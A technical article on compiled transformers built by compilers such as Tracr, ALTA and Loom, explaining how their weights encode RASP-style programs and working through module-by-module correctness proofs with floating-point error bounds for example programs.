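# Compiled transformers with known algorithms as test cases for modular verification

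## Programs for transformers and proofs built from parts

A compiled transformer is a neural network whose weights a compiler generates from a short program. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, ordinarily get their weights from training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers little by little until the network's output fits a body of data. People specify how such models learn but not what they learn (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The makers of a compiled transformer, by contrast, know what every part of it does, so it is a natural test case for modular verification, a method from software engineering that proves a large system correct by proving statements about its parts and then combining them.

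### What a transformer computes

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. For each position it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that initially encodes the token and its place in the sequence. Each layer reads these vectors and adds the result of its computation back to them. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream, and earlier layers use it to pass results to later ones.

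The layers come in pairs, or blocks. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write one block as two updates, where H holds the residual-stream vectors of all positions:

H′ = H + Attn(H)

H″ = H′ + MLP(H′)

The attention layer, Attn, moves information between positions using several attention heads in parallel. At each position, a head forms a query and scores it against a key at every position it could read from. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head writes the weighted average of the values at those positions. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. If one position's score is 10 below another's, it still gets about 0.00005 times the other's weight. Any proof about attention has to account for these small weights.

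The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer is a small network that processes each position separately. It can compute complicated functions of the information already at a position, but it cannot use information from other positions.

### RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, a programming language whose operations match these two kinds of layer. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads its input one token at a time, had long had an abstract counterpart in finite state machines, but transformers had none.

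The basic variable in RASP is the s-op (sequence operator), which holds one value for each position. RASP has two built-in s-ops. On the input "hello", `tokens` gives h, e, l, l, o and `indices` gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. An elementwise operation, which an MLP layer performs, changes each value independently of the other positions. For example, `3*indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.

Moving information between positions takes two steps. The operation `select` compares two s-ops and returns a selector, a square table of zeros and ones. The rows stand for the positions that read and the columns for the positions they may read from. On a three-token input, `select(indices, [1, 0, 2], <)` marks, in each row, the columns whose index is smaller than that row's number in the list:

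| | column 0 | column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 0 (smaller than 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| row 1 (smaller than 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| row 2 (smaller than 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

`aggregate` then averages the values of an s-op over the marked columns in each row. With the values 10, 20, 30, this selector gives 10, 0, 15, where 0 is the default for a row with no marked columns. A selector corresponds to a head's attention pattern, and `aggregate` corresponds to the averaging that follows.

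RASP leaves out operations that a transformer cannot perform. A program has no loops whose length depends on the input, since a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and a selector must decide about each pair of positions separately. Weiss and colleagues could therefore determine from a program how many layers and heads are enough to run it. They did not turn programs into actual weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) did so in *Tracr*, with a compiler from Google DeepMind. A later variant of the language, C-RASP, is based on counting and has semantics precise enough for model checkers, which are programs that determine whether a formal description has a given property.

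One program, `frac_prevs`, will serve as the standard example. It computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input x a c x, the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line lets each position read itself and everything before it, and the third line averages the values at those positions.

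| Position | Token | `is_x` | Positions read | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1/1 = 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2 |

Weiss and colleagues use `frac_prevs` to build a bracket checker. At each position, the checker subtracts the fraction of closing brackets so far from the fraction of opening ones. The result is negative exactly where more brackets have closed than opened. In a transformer, the first line of `frac_prevs` needs one MLP layer, and the other two lines together need one attention head.

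### Modules and contracts

A module is a part of a network, such as one attention head or one MLP layer, that a proof treats as a unit. A contract states that a module's output has a given property for every input that meets a stated assumption. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, defines a contract as an assumption A and a guarantee G, and a module satisfies it when A implies G. A contract guarantees nothing when its assumption fails, so a proof about the whole system must also show that the assumptions hold where the modules run.

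Computer scientists call this style of argument assume-guarantee reasoning. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) give its simplest rule in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*. If a component has property P whenever A holds, and the rest of the system makes A hold, then the combined system has P, and nobody has to analyse the combination. In their emergency braking example, the contract for the brakes and the vehicle is that the car stops within three seconds if the camera software reports a red light. The contract for the camera's neural network is that it labels images correctly within certain regions around known examples. Together, the contracts guarantee that the car stops at red lights, but only for images inside those regions, so they want a monitor to catch everything outside them.

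The same reasoning works with numbers. Take a network for `frac_prevs` whose parts are slightly inexact; the figures here are for illustration only.

- **MLP layer.** Assumption: the residual stream at a position holds the code of some token in the vocabulary. Guarantee: the layer writes a number within 0.01 of 1 if the token is "x", and within 0.01 of 0 if it is not.
- **Attention head.** Assumption: at every position j the number v_j lies within 0.01 of the correct value b_j, which is 1 or 0. Guarantee: the head's output lies within 0.014 of the correct fraction.

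The MLP layer's contract needs one check per token in the vocabulary. The head's contract needs an argument. At the k-th token the ideal weights u_j are 1/k on each of the first k tokens and 0 on the rest. The real weights w_j come from softmax and miss these slightly; suppose a calculation shows that the misses, added up without regard to sign, never exceed 0.004. The head outputs Σ w_j v_j where it should output Σ u_j b_j, and the difference splits in two:

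Σ w_j v_j − Σ u_j b_j = Σ w_j (v_j − b_j) + Σ (w_j − u_j) b_j

The first sum has size at most 0.01, because the weights are positive and add up to one. The second has size at most 0.004, because no b_j exceeds 1. The head therefore satisfies its contract. The MLP layer guarantees exactly what the head assumes, so the whole network is within 0.014 of the right answer at every position of every sequence for which the calculation about the weights holds.

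An error bound can yield an exact answer. Among sequences of up to six tokens, the closest possible fractions, such as 1/5 and 1/6, are 1/30 apart. An error of at most 0.014 is less than half that gap, so rounding to the nearest possible fraction always gives the correct one. At seven tokens the gap shrinks to 1/42 and the bound no longer guarantees the correct answer, although the network may still be right.

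Modular verification takes far fewer checks than testing every input. With a vocabulary of four tokens, there are 1,048,576 sequences of length ten. Verifying the MLP layer's contract takes four checks at any sequence length, and the head's weights, which depend only on positions, take one calculation for each of the ten positions.

Testing can miss errors that the proof covers. Suppose the MLP layer writes 0.99 for "x" and 0.01 for everything else, and the head averages perfectly. On x a c x the last output is (0.99 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.99)/4, the correct 1/2. A tester who checked only that output would find no error, but the output at the first position is off by 0.01. When there are few inputs, running all of them is itself a proof. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, notes that enumerating the 128 inputs of each of his small tasks settles whether a network gives the right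 answer on them. Continuous inputs cannot all be enumerated. Păsăreanu and colleagues first ran a collision-avoidance network for drones on 2,662,704 input points. A solver, a program that searches for a violation or shows that none exists, then proved 177 regions around such points safe, 52 of them only against particular wrong outputs. Somani's proofs hold only for the declared inputs and for a network in exact arithmetic, while computers run networks with rounded numbers.

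### Where the parts of a trained network begin and end

Păsăreanu and colleagues say the main challenge of the method is choosing assumptions and guarantees, which is usually difficult manual work. It is harder still for a trained network, because nobody can say in advance which parts do which job. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research into networks' internal mechanisms, describes problems with the obvious ways to divide a network. Single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, whole layers are too coarse, and some representations may span more than one layer.

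Part of the difficulty is superposition, in which a network stores more variables than it has dimensions. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions, so some of the stored directions overlap, and reading one variable also picks up a little of the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks and left open how far it carries over to real ones. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, networks can tolerate the overlap when few variables are active at once, because interference is then rare and small. A proof, however, must cover the worst combination of values its assumptions permit, so a contract about one variable has to bound all the variables that overlap with it.

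Experiments also suggest that there may be no single correct set of parts to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. It found several circuits (subsets of a network's parts that carry out the task) that reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms that fitted the same network. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 recurrent networks all learned to track whether a sequence of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, with 100% accuracy. The researchers looked for the smallest set of units that carried the answer by replacing the units' activations with those from another input. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

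This is less of a problem for verification than for explanation, because a proof can use any division into parts whose contracts hold and fit together. It is hard, though, to find a division whose bounds stay tight. Ladner and Althoff propose to cut a language model at its blocks and show that every possible output of each block lies within the set of inputs already verified for the next. They have not yet closed that chain because the sets they can verify are still too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Somani ran into a different obstacle in a model of similar size. Even for the simple task of choosing the right closing bracket, the only circuit that matched exactly kept all 144 attention heads. He did verify a circuit with three connections for closing quotation marks, but only after replacing its attention with a program of his own.

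A compiled model removes this obstacle. Tracr gives each s-op its own set of dimensions in the residual stream, orthogonal to the others, and turns each operation of the program into an identifiable attention or MLP component. The boundaries between parts are therefore known in advance, and the program supplies their contracts. For example, one line defines what `is_x` should contain. If a proof method fails on such a model, a mistaken guess about what the parts do cannot be the cause. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) ranks benchmarks with circuits known by construction as the clearest established source of this kind of ground truth for methods that locate circuits.

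Lindner and colleagues warn that compiled models will always be simpler than trained ones and that results on them may not carry over. A tool that passes a test on a compiled model has therefore met only a minimum standard. The value of these test cases depends on three questions. What does a proof about a compiled model establish when its program already states what the model should do? Does the compiled structure survive compressing the model into fewer dimensions or training it further, as would happen to any part of a practical system? How closely do models that learned a task from data resemble models compiled for the same task?

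## How a compiler writes the weights

Tracr compiles a RASP program into a network, given a vocabulary and a maximum sequence length. Lindner and colleagues divide the compilation into six steps, which determine where the network stores each variable, which values the variable can take and which component computes it. A proof about the finished network starts from this information.

### Tracr's six steps

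Tracr first traces the program into a graph that runs from `tokens` and `indices` to the output, with each operation in between as a node. In `frac_prevs`, the node `is_x` depends on `tokens`, and the output depends on `is_x` and, through the selector, on `indices`.

In the second step, Tracr uses simple rules to list the values each s-op can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary is finite and the input has a maximum length. With the tokens x and y and at most three positions, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. The list may include values that never occur. These take up space but do not weaken a proof, since a contract that holds for the whole list also holds for the values that do occur.

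The compiler needs the list because its default encoding of an s-op, called categorical or one-hot, gives each possible value its own dimension, which holds 1 when the s-op has that value and 0 otherwise. The alternative is a numerical encoding, which stores the value as a number in a single dimension. The programmer chooses between them, and the choice restricts what an attention head can do. A head averages the values it reads. This works for numbers, but the average of the one-hot codes for "a" and "b" is half of each, which is not the code of any token. A head can therefore move categorical values only if it never reads from more than one position at a time. Its queries and keys must always be categorical.

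In the third step, Tracr translates each node separately, using a library of hand-designed blocks. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP. If its input and output are categorical, the MLP works as a lookup table. An operation on two s-ops needs an entry for every pair of values, so two s-ops with 20 values each need 400 entries. A hidden unit can detect one such pair by computing max(0, p + q − 1), where p and q are the dimensions for the two values. The result is 1 if both dimensions are 1, and 0 otherwise. For numerical inputs, the first layer of the MLP sorts the number into a bucket and the second gives each bucket its output value. Tracr already has the set of possible numbers, so it can place the buckets around them.

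Tracr compiles a `select` and its `aggregate` into an attention head. It builds a score table that gives 1 to each combination of query and key values that the selector accepts, and 0 to the rest. It then multiplies the scores by 100, a factor that Lindner and colleagues call the inverse temperature. In `frac_prevs`, each position gives a score of 100 to itself and everything before it, and 0 to everything after it. Softmax then gives the selected positions almost equal weights, and each later position about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ times the weight of a selected one.

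When a selector row marks no columns, all-zero scores would make softmax spread the weight evenly, as if the selector had marked every column. Tracr avoids this by requiring each input to start with a beginning-of-sequence token, BOS, which ordinarily gets a score of 50. When the selector marks any other position, that position outscores BOS by 50, and BOS receives about 2 × 10⁻²² times that position's weight. When the selector marks nothing, BOS outscores every other position, takes nearly all the weight, and supplies RASP's default value.

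The fourth step assigns the blocks to layers. A transformer alternates attention and MLP layers, and every block must come after the blocks whose results it uses. Finding the shortest arrangement is an optimisation problem, which Tracr handles with a heuristic based on the longest path from the input to each node. It then puts blocks that can run in parallel into the same layer. The resulting arrangement is correct but not always the shortest. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which uses 121 RASP programs, notes that compiled models often have more layers than they need.

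In the fifth step, Tracr builds the residual stream as the direct sum of the spaces of all the s-ops, so each s-op gets its own dimensions. If one s-op needs five dimensions and another needs three, together they take up eight. Each s-op keeps its dimensions through the whole network, even if only one layer reads them.

Up to this point, Tracr works in an intermediate language called Craft, whose dimensions have names such as `tokens:x`. The sixth step turns the Craft model into ordinary weight matrices. Tracr merges parallel MLPs into one layer and parallel heads into another. It splits each head's score table into query and key matrices. It also splits the head's information-moving part into value and output matrices. The result fits a standard transformer without layer normalisation, an operation in most transformers that rescales the residual-stream vector.

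### Two compiled programs

Lindner and colleagues compile `frac_prevs` for the tokens a, b, c and x. The model has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input embeddings. These are the one-hot codes for tokens and positions, including one for BOS, and a dimension named `one` that always holds 1 and supplies constants to the MLPs. The other two dimensions hold the numbers `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On the input x a c x, preceded by BOS, the layers do the following:

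| Layer | Effect at the positions x, a, c, x |
|---|---|
| Attention 1 | nothing |
| MLP 1 | writes 1, 0, 0, 1 to `is_x` |
| Attention 2 | writes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to `frac_prevs` |
| MLP 2 | nothing |

Two of the four layers do nothing because attention comes first in each block, and this program needs the MLP first. A longer program can use idle layers. The subtraction in the bracket checker still needs only four layers, because its two copies of `frac_prevs` run in parallel and MLP 2 subtracts one result from the other.

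The program `sort_unique`, which sorts distinct numbers, shows how a transformer can count. For each token, it counts the smaller tokens in the sequence, which gives the token's position in the sorted order. RASP has an operation for this, `selector_width`, which counts the ones in each row of a selector. An attention head only averages, so Tracr gets the count indirectly. It raises the score of BOS to 100, so BOS always shares the weight equally with the w selected tokens, and makes the head read 1 from BOS and 0 from everything else. The head's output is then 1/(1 + w). The next MLP computes 1/x − 1, which recovers w.

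| Token | Smaller tokens (w) | Output of the head | Output of the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

A second head moves each token to its new position. Position 0 reads the token whose count is 0, and so on, so the output is 10, 20, 30. The MLP only has to be accurate at the values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Like the fractions in `frac_prevs`, these values get closer together as sequences grow, and for ten tokens the smallest gap is 1/90.

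The "unique" in the program's name is an assumption, in the sense of a contract, that no number in the input repeats. On the input 5 5, both tokens have a count of 0, so position 1 finds no match and reads from BOS. Lindner and colleagues also give a version that handles repeated numbers by adding a small multiple of each token's position to its sort key.

### What Tracr cannot compile

RASP lets a program combine selectors with `and`, `or` and `not`. Tracr generally does not, because one attention head cannot compute every such combination. A compiler can still implement `and` by adding the two selectors' scores. If each selector gives matching positions 1 and other positions 0, positions that match both get 2 and the rest get at most 1. If BOS is set to 1.5 and all the scores are multiplied by 100, double matches get 200, BOS gets 150 and other positions get at most 100, so softmax puts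 nearly all the attention on the double matches.

The same sum fails for `or`. A position that matches only one selector should get as much weight as one that matches both, but the first scores 100 and the second scores 200. Softmax then gives the first almost no weight, because the large factor that suppresses unselected positions also suppresses this one.

No other choice of scores solves the problem in general. Lindner and colleagues prove this for selectors that compare four separate s-ops, each stored in its own dimensions. A position's score is then a sum of contributions [q, k], one for each pair of query and key values. Here q_A and q_B are the reading position's values for the two selectors, and k_A and k_B are the values at the position it may read from.

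1. Choose values q_B and k_B that satisfy B. A position with this k_B belongs to the `or` whatever its k_A is, so all such positions must have equal scores. For two possible values k and k′ of k_A, this means [q_A, k] − [q_A, k′] = [q_B, k′] − [q_B, k]. The right-hand side does not contain q_A, so the left-hand side cannot depend on it either.
2. Now choose values of q_B and k_B that do not satisfy B, so that A alone decides. The ranking of the positions by k_A is still the same for every q_A, because the differences between their scores do not depend on q_A.
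3. Softmax can select only the top of that ranking, so A must select the same key values for every query value, or none at all.

A test for equality breaks this condition, since the query 1 must select the key 1 and the query 2 must select the key 2. A programmer can still combine two selectors that compare the same two s-ops by writing them as one selector with a longer condition. Otherwise, an MLP can first build new s-ops whose values are pairs, and a single selector can compare those. This multiplies the dimensions, so two ten-valued s-ops become one with a hundred values. The extra MLP would also end the exact match between selectors in the program and heads in the model, which is one reason Tracr does not make this change automatically. Lindner and colleagues still compiled programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper, after rewriting a few of the programs.

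They list further limits. Attention in RASP is binary, so a head cannot give one selected position more weight than another. A RASP program produces a definite output, whereas circuits in language models often work by raising or lowering the probabilities of next tokens. Compiled models also waste dimensions by reserving them in every layer, so Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the models. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) adds that many current models break Tracr's assumptions of biases in the MLPs, absolute position codes and no normalisation. Many of them normalise, leave out the biases and encode positions by rotating queries and keys. A proof about a Tracr model therefore does not directly apply to the same algorithm in such an architecture.

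### What the compiler gives a verifier

For a model that Tracr can compile, a verifier has the following facts before looking at a single weight:

- the vocabulary, the maximum length and the rule that BOS comes first, which together define the inputs that the proof must cover
- for each s-op, a finite list that includes every value it can take
- for each s-op, the dimensions that hold it and the meaning of each one
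- for each operation, the MLP units or the attention head that compute it, the s-ops they read and the s-op they write
- the order of the layers, in which every block runs after the blocks it depends on
- for each head, the intended scores of selected positions, unselected positions and BOS
- a single writer for each s-op, so that its value, once written, stays the same through all later layers

In a compiled transformer, no later component writes to the dimensions that hold a result, which saves the most work in a proof. For a trained network, the proof must also show that later layers don't disturb the result before something reads it.

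These facts describe what the compiler is supposed to do. Tracr comes with a test suite but no proof of its own correctness, and a mistake in its code could make any of these facts false. Such mistakes do happen in hand-designed constructions, and Lindner and colleagues thank a reader for finding an error in how an earlier draft combined selectors with `and`. A verifier must therefore check the facts against the actual weights as part of the correctness proof for the compiled blocks. Tracr makes this easier by letting users read out the residual stream, each layer's output and the attention scores.

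### ALTA

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Google later built a second compiler, *ALTA*, with its own language (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024). It removes two of Tracr's restrictions. Tracr has no loops, and its lookup tables grow with the number of possible combinations of values. ALTA allows loops by using the same weights in every layer, so each layer is one pass through the loop. The number of passes can depend on the input.

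Their main example computes parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even). Each position starts with its own bit as its parity, and only the first position is marked as done. In each pass, two attention heads fetch the parity and the done mark from the position to the left. If that position is done and the current one is not, the MLP combines the two parities and marks the current position as done. On the input 1 0 1, the parities become 1 1 1 after the first pass and 1 1 0 after the second. For N bits, the last position holds the parity of the whole sequence after N − 1 passes.

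ALTA represents the MLP's computation as a list of rules and compiles each rule to one hidden unit. One of the parity rules sets `parity` to 0 if `done` is 0, `done_left` is 1, `parity_left` is 1 and `parity` is 1. Its unit adds up the four dimensions for these values and subtracts 3. The result is 1 if all four conditions hold and 0 or less otherwise, and the network clips negative results to 0. If the unit is on, it subtracts 1 from the dimension for `parity` = 1 and adds 1 to the dimension for `parity` = 0. The MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so this changes the stored value of `parity` from 1 to 0.

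Shaw and colleagues show that, for programs with only categorical variables, this construction is exact. If V is any assignment of values to the variables, e(V) is its code in the residual stream, f is the function that the rules define and M is the compiled MLP including its residual connection, then

M(e(V)) = e(f(V))

This is a contract with a proof that holds for every program of this type, so a verifier does not have to check each table separately. The proof covers only the MLP. The attention heads still use softmax, with the same factor of 100 as in Tracr, and match the program only approximately.

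The rules also keep the MLPs small, even for large programs. Checking whether a string of N characters, each with K possible values, is in a list of V words takes K^N entries in a complete lookup table but only V rules in ALTA. Shaw and colleagues wrote a program for SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, but its MLPs need fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions. However, the longest examples take up to 512 layers. The compiled model was right on every example in the dataset.

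In ALTA, unlike in Tracr, a selector can only test whether a key equals the query or belongs to a set of values that the query holds. The MLP before it can prepare those sets, so the restriction does not limit which selectors a program can express. Like Tracr, ALTA handles probabilities and numerical computation poorly. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) modified the compiler to store two-valued variables in one dimension and to add 1 to a running total of any size, or subtract 1 from it, with just two rules.

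An ALTA program runs the same layer in a loop, and its variables change from pass to pass, so the verifier can't assume that a value stays fixed once written. The proof needs a property that holds at the start and that every pass preserves, such as "every position marked as done holds the correct parity". A proof about that one layer then covers any number of passes.

### Programs as data, and programs in plain language

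Other constructions turn the transformer into a general-purpose computer. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) describes an eight-layer transformer that executes one machine instruction per forward pass. It supports 22 instructions, and a separate compiler translates a subset of C into them. An earlier design by Giannou and colleagues needed ten layers to execute one instruction.

| | Tracr | ALTA | Loom |
|---|---|---|---|
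| Source language | RASP | ALTA's own language | a subset of C |
| Location of the program | the weights | the weights | the input |
| Depth | as many layers as the program needs | one layer, repeated | eight layers, repeated for each instruction |
| Factor applied to attention scores | 100 | 100 | 10 |

A Loom program is part of the input, so the weights are the same for every program. A proof about the weights would therefore only have to show that each instruction works. Checking that a particular C program is correct would then be ordinary software verification.

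Turkcan proves that the layer for subtraction is correct. The layer uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. For a whole number t, ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) is therefore 1 if t is at least 0 and 0 if t is negative. Three such tests for each binary digit, using six hidden units, give the exact answer. Turkcan also ran the layer on all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers. The proof assumes inputs of exactly +1 or −1, the values Loom uses for binary digits. Attention introduces small errors, so another layer at the end of each instruction resets any stored digit within 0.1 of +1 or −1 to that exact value. If the errors always stay below this limit, they cannot accumulate from one instruction to the next. Loom's search instruction works only if all the values in an array are different, which the compiler does not check.

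The company Percepta announced a similar system in its *Field Notes* (2026) and claims that it runs arbitrary C programs for millions of steps. According to Turkcan, the system has seven layers and 36 dimensions, takes the program as input tokens and writes out a growing record of the computation. Loom instead keeps a state of fixed size.

Some recent compilers write into an existing language model instead of building a new transformer. *A CPU Inside an LLM* computes the weights of exact circuits and places them in a pretrained model without any training. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) compiles a small trained network into layers added to a larger model. It trains the small network under the larger model's numerical limits so that the copy can reproduce its calculations exactly. It also lists related projects that have put a processor and a file system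 into versions of Qwen, a family of openly available language models. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) instead trains a pretrained model to imitate the layers of a Tracr model. Unlike compilation, this training does not guarantee an exact copy.

A transformer can also be translated into a program. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) uses B-RASP, a version of RASP in which every value is true or false. Any transformer in which each head reads from exactly one earlier position has an equivalent B-RASP program, and every B-RASP program has an equivalent transformer of this type. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) collects methods for constructing transformers by hand.

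In 2026 several groups used large language models instead of compilers to write the weights. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), an agent starts from an explanation and writes a transformer to match it. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) asked models to write networks that play games. The models appeared to design a strategy with simple rules and then translate it into units that act as switches. One network used only 815 of its 20,486 weights. The models' notes explain what the units are for, but no compiler ensures that the weights match the notes.

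Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, show why such networks need proofs. They examined 15 networks, none of them transformers, that a language model had written from plain-language descriptions. One, meant to find the day of the week for any date, was always off by one day because the model had written a constant as 4 instead of 5. After correcting it, they could certify 12 of the 15 for every input in a stated range. For a network that checks card numbers, the range was all 10¹⁶ possible numbers. They also proved that a network for shortest paths is exact up to a distance of 4,096 and fails beyond it, and it failed where they had predicted.

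The certificates hold for the rounded arithmetic that computers use. The standard 32-bit floating-point format represents whole numbers exactly up to 2²⁴. If the absolute values of the terms in a unit's sum add up to less than 2²⁴ times the smallest step the layer uses, no rounding occurs, whatever the order of addition. Running the implemented network on every input then proves how it behaves. The theorem covers weighted sums, ReLU and simple pooling, but not the exponentials in softmax. The MLPs of a compiled transformer may meet its conditions, but the attention heads need a bound on their error.

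## A proof of a compiled model, module by module

`frac_prevs` and `sort_unique` are small enough to verify completely. The proofs below start from the scores and block designs that Lindner and colleagues published for Tracr. They gave no error bounds. The bounds, counts of checks and worked examples of failure below are new calculations from those designs, and no proof assistant has checked them.

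### `frac_prevs`

The proof covers every input that consists of BOS followed by one to ten tokens from a, b, c and x. It must show that when the compiled model runs in single precision (32-bit numbers), the final value in the `frac_prevs` dimension is within 6 × 10⁻⁷ of the true fraction at every token.

Most of the work concerns the attention head. At the k-th of n tokens, k positions have a score of 100, BOS has 50 and the n − k later tokens have 0. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all of them. After cancelling e¹⁰⁰, each selected position has the weight

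1/(k + δ), where δ = e⁻⁵⁰ + (n − k) · e⁻¹⁰⁰

The ideal weight is 1/k. BOS has 0 in `is_x`, so its only effect is to take weight away from the selected tokens. Each later "x" adds at most e⁻¹⁰⁰/k to the output. The output therefore differs from the true fraction by at most δ/k, which is less than 2 × 10⁻²².

Single precision cannot resolve an error that small, because each operation can introduce a relative error of up to 6 × 10⁻⁸. Since e¹⁰⁰ is larger than the largest single-precision number, the softmax code has to subtract the highest score from all scores before exponentiating. The selected positions then contribute exactly 1 each, BOS contributes 2 × 10⁻²², and the sum rounds to exactly k. The remaining errors come from dividing 1 by k and adding up the weights of the "x" tokens. Ten tokens require at most ten roundings, so the total error is at most 6 × 10⁻⁷.

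This bound depends on all selected positions having exactly the same score. Near 100, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ apart. If the scores of the "x" tokens were one step above the others, the output could shift by 2 × 10⁻⁶, more than all the other rounding errors combined. The verifier can rule this out by computing the scores on the machine that will run the model. Each score depends only on a pair of positions, so ten positions require computing 100 scores.

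Each layer now has a contract:

| Layer | Assumption | Guarantee | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | none | writes nothing | its output weights are zero |
| MLP 1 | the token dimensions hold the code of one token | writes 1 to `is_x` for "x", and 0 for a, b, c and BOS | five inputs |
| Attention 2 | the position codes are intact, and `is_x` is exactly 0 or 1, with 0 at BOS | writes the fraction to `frac_prevs`, within 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 scores and the argument above |
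| MLP 2 | none | writes nothing | its output weights are zero |

The guarantee for MLP 1 is exact because a lookup table needs only small whole-number weights, which meet the condition under which Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that sums have no rounding error.

The proof also requires each block to write only to its own dimensions, which is called a frame condition in software verification. The output matrix of MLP 1 must be zero for every dimension except `is_x`, and that of Attention 2 must be zero for every dimension except `frac_prevs`. Without this condition, a faulty MLP 2 could add 0.02 to `frac_prevs` wherever the token is "c", making the model's output wrong even though the contracts of MLP 1 and Attention 2 still hold.

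The contracts combine as follows:

1. The embedding writes the codes for tokens and positions, and sets `is_x` and `frac_prevs` to 0.
2. Attention 1 changes nothing, so the assumption of MLP 1 holds.
3. MLP 1 writes the correct `is_x`. By the frame condition it leaves the position codes alone, so both assumptions of Attention 2 hold.
4. Attention 2 writes the fraction.
5. MLP 2 changes nothing, so the fraction reaches the output.

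As before, rounding to the nearest possible fraction gives the exact answer while the error is below half the smallest gap, which is 1/(n(n − 1)) for n tokens. The error bound grows with n while the gap shrinks, so the number format limits the length for which the proof works:

| Number format | Error per operation | Longest sequence with a guaranteed exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 4 × 10⁻³ | 5 tokens |
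| half precision | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 tokens |
| single precision | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 203 tokens |

These limits again assume equal scores, and the network may well be right beyond them. But a proof in single precision does not cover the same weights in a smaller format. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified a network that computes distances in a maze. Their certificate covers 1.39 million steps in single precision, but in half precision the network gives wrong answers from step 684.

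### `sort_unique`

Sorting uses three modules: a head that counts how many tokens are smaller than each token, an MLP that decodes the count, and a head that moves each token to its sorted position. In this example, the vocabulary is ten numbers, and each sequence has up to ten distinct tokens.

**Counting head.** If each position holds the code of a number, the head is guaranteed to write 1/(1 + w), to within 10⁻⁵, at a token with w smaller tokens. BOS has the same score as the selected tokens in this head, so the unselected tokens take less than 10⁻⁴² of the weight. The 10⁻⁵ tolerance leaves room for rounding, including scores that differ by one rounding step.

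**Decoding MLP.** The possible inputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10. The values for w and w + 1 are

1/(w + 1) − 1/(w + 2) = 1/((w + 1)(w + 2))

apart, which is 1/90 at the closest. An MLP that puts its borders halfway between neighbouring values should therefore remove any error below 1/180, or about 0.0056.

A ReLU network cannot jump at a border, however. It can build a steep ramp from two units:

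ReLU(L(x − t) + 1) − ReLU(L(x − t))

This is 0 up to t − 1/L, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from t onwards. The input must not land on the ramp, so the ramp's width plus the input error must fit into half the gap. For ten tokens, L has to be at least 181. With L = 200, the ramp takes up 0.005 of the available 0.0056, leaving more than enough room for an input error of 10⁻⁵. The MLP is then guaranteed to write the one-hot code of w, with every entry correct to within 0.001. That tolerance covers rounding in the ramps, where the computer subtracts numbers as large as 200.

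With L = 100, the contract fails on inputs longer than seven tokens. At ten tokens, the largest number has a count of 9, and the MLP writes 0.56 for "nine" and 0.44 for "eight". The next head would still select this number, because its score of 56 exceeds BOS's 50. At eleven tokens, the largest number scores only 45, so the last position reads BOS instead and the number is missing from the output. Tracr's setting for MLP accuracy defaults to 100. The weights will show whether this setting acts directly as the slope L. If it does, a verifier should expect errors on longer sequences.

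The MLP's contract also needs a clause about BOS. The counting head writes 1 at the BOS position, which decodes to a count of 0. If that code stayed, position 0 would give BOS a score of 150 (the usual 50 plus 100 for the match) and read BOS instead of the smallest number. Tracr therefore makes the MLP erase what the counting block wrote at BOS. To do so, the MLP also writes to the counting head's output dimension, so the frame condition applies to the head and the MLP as a pair.

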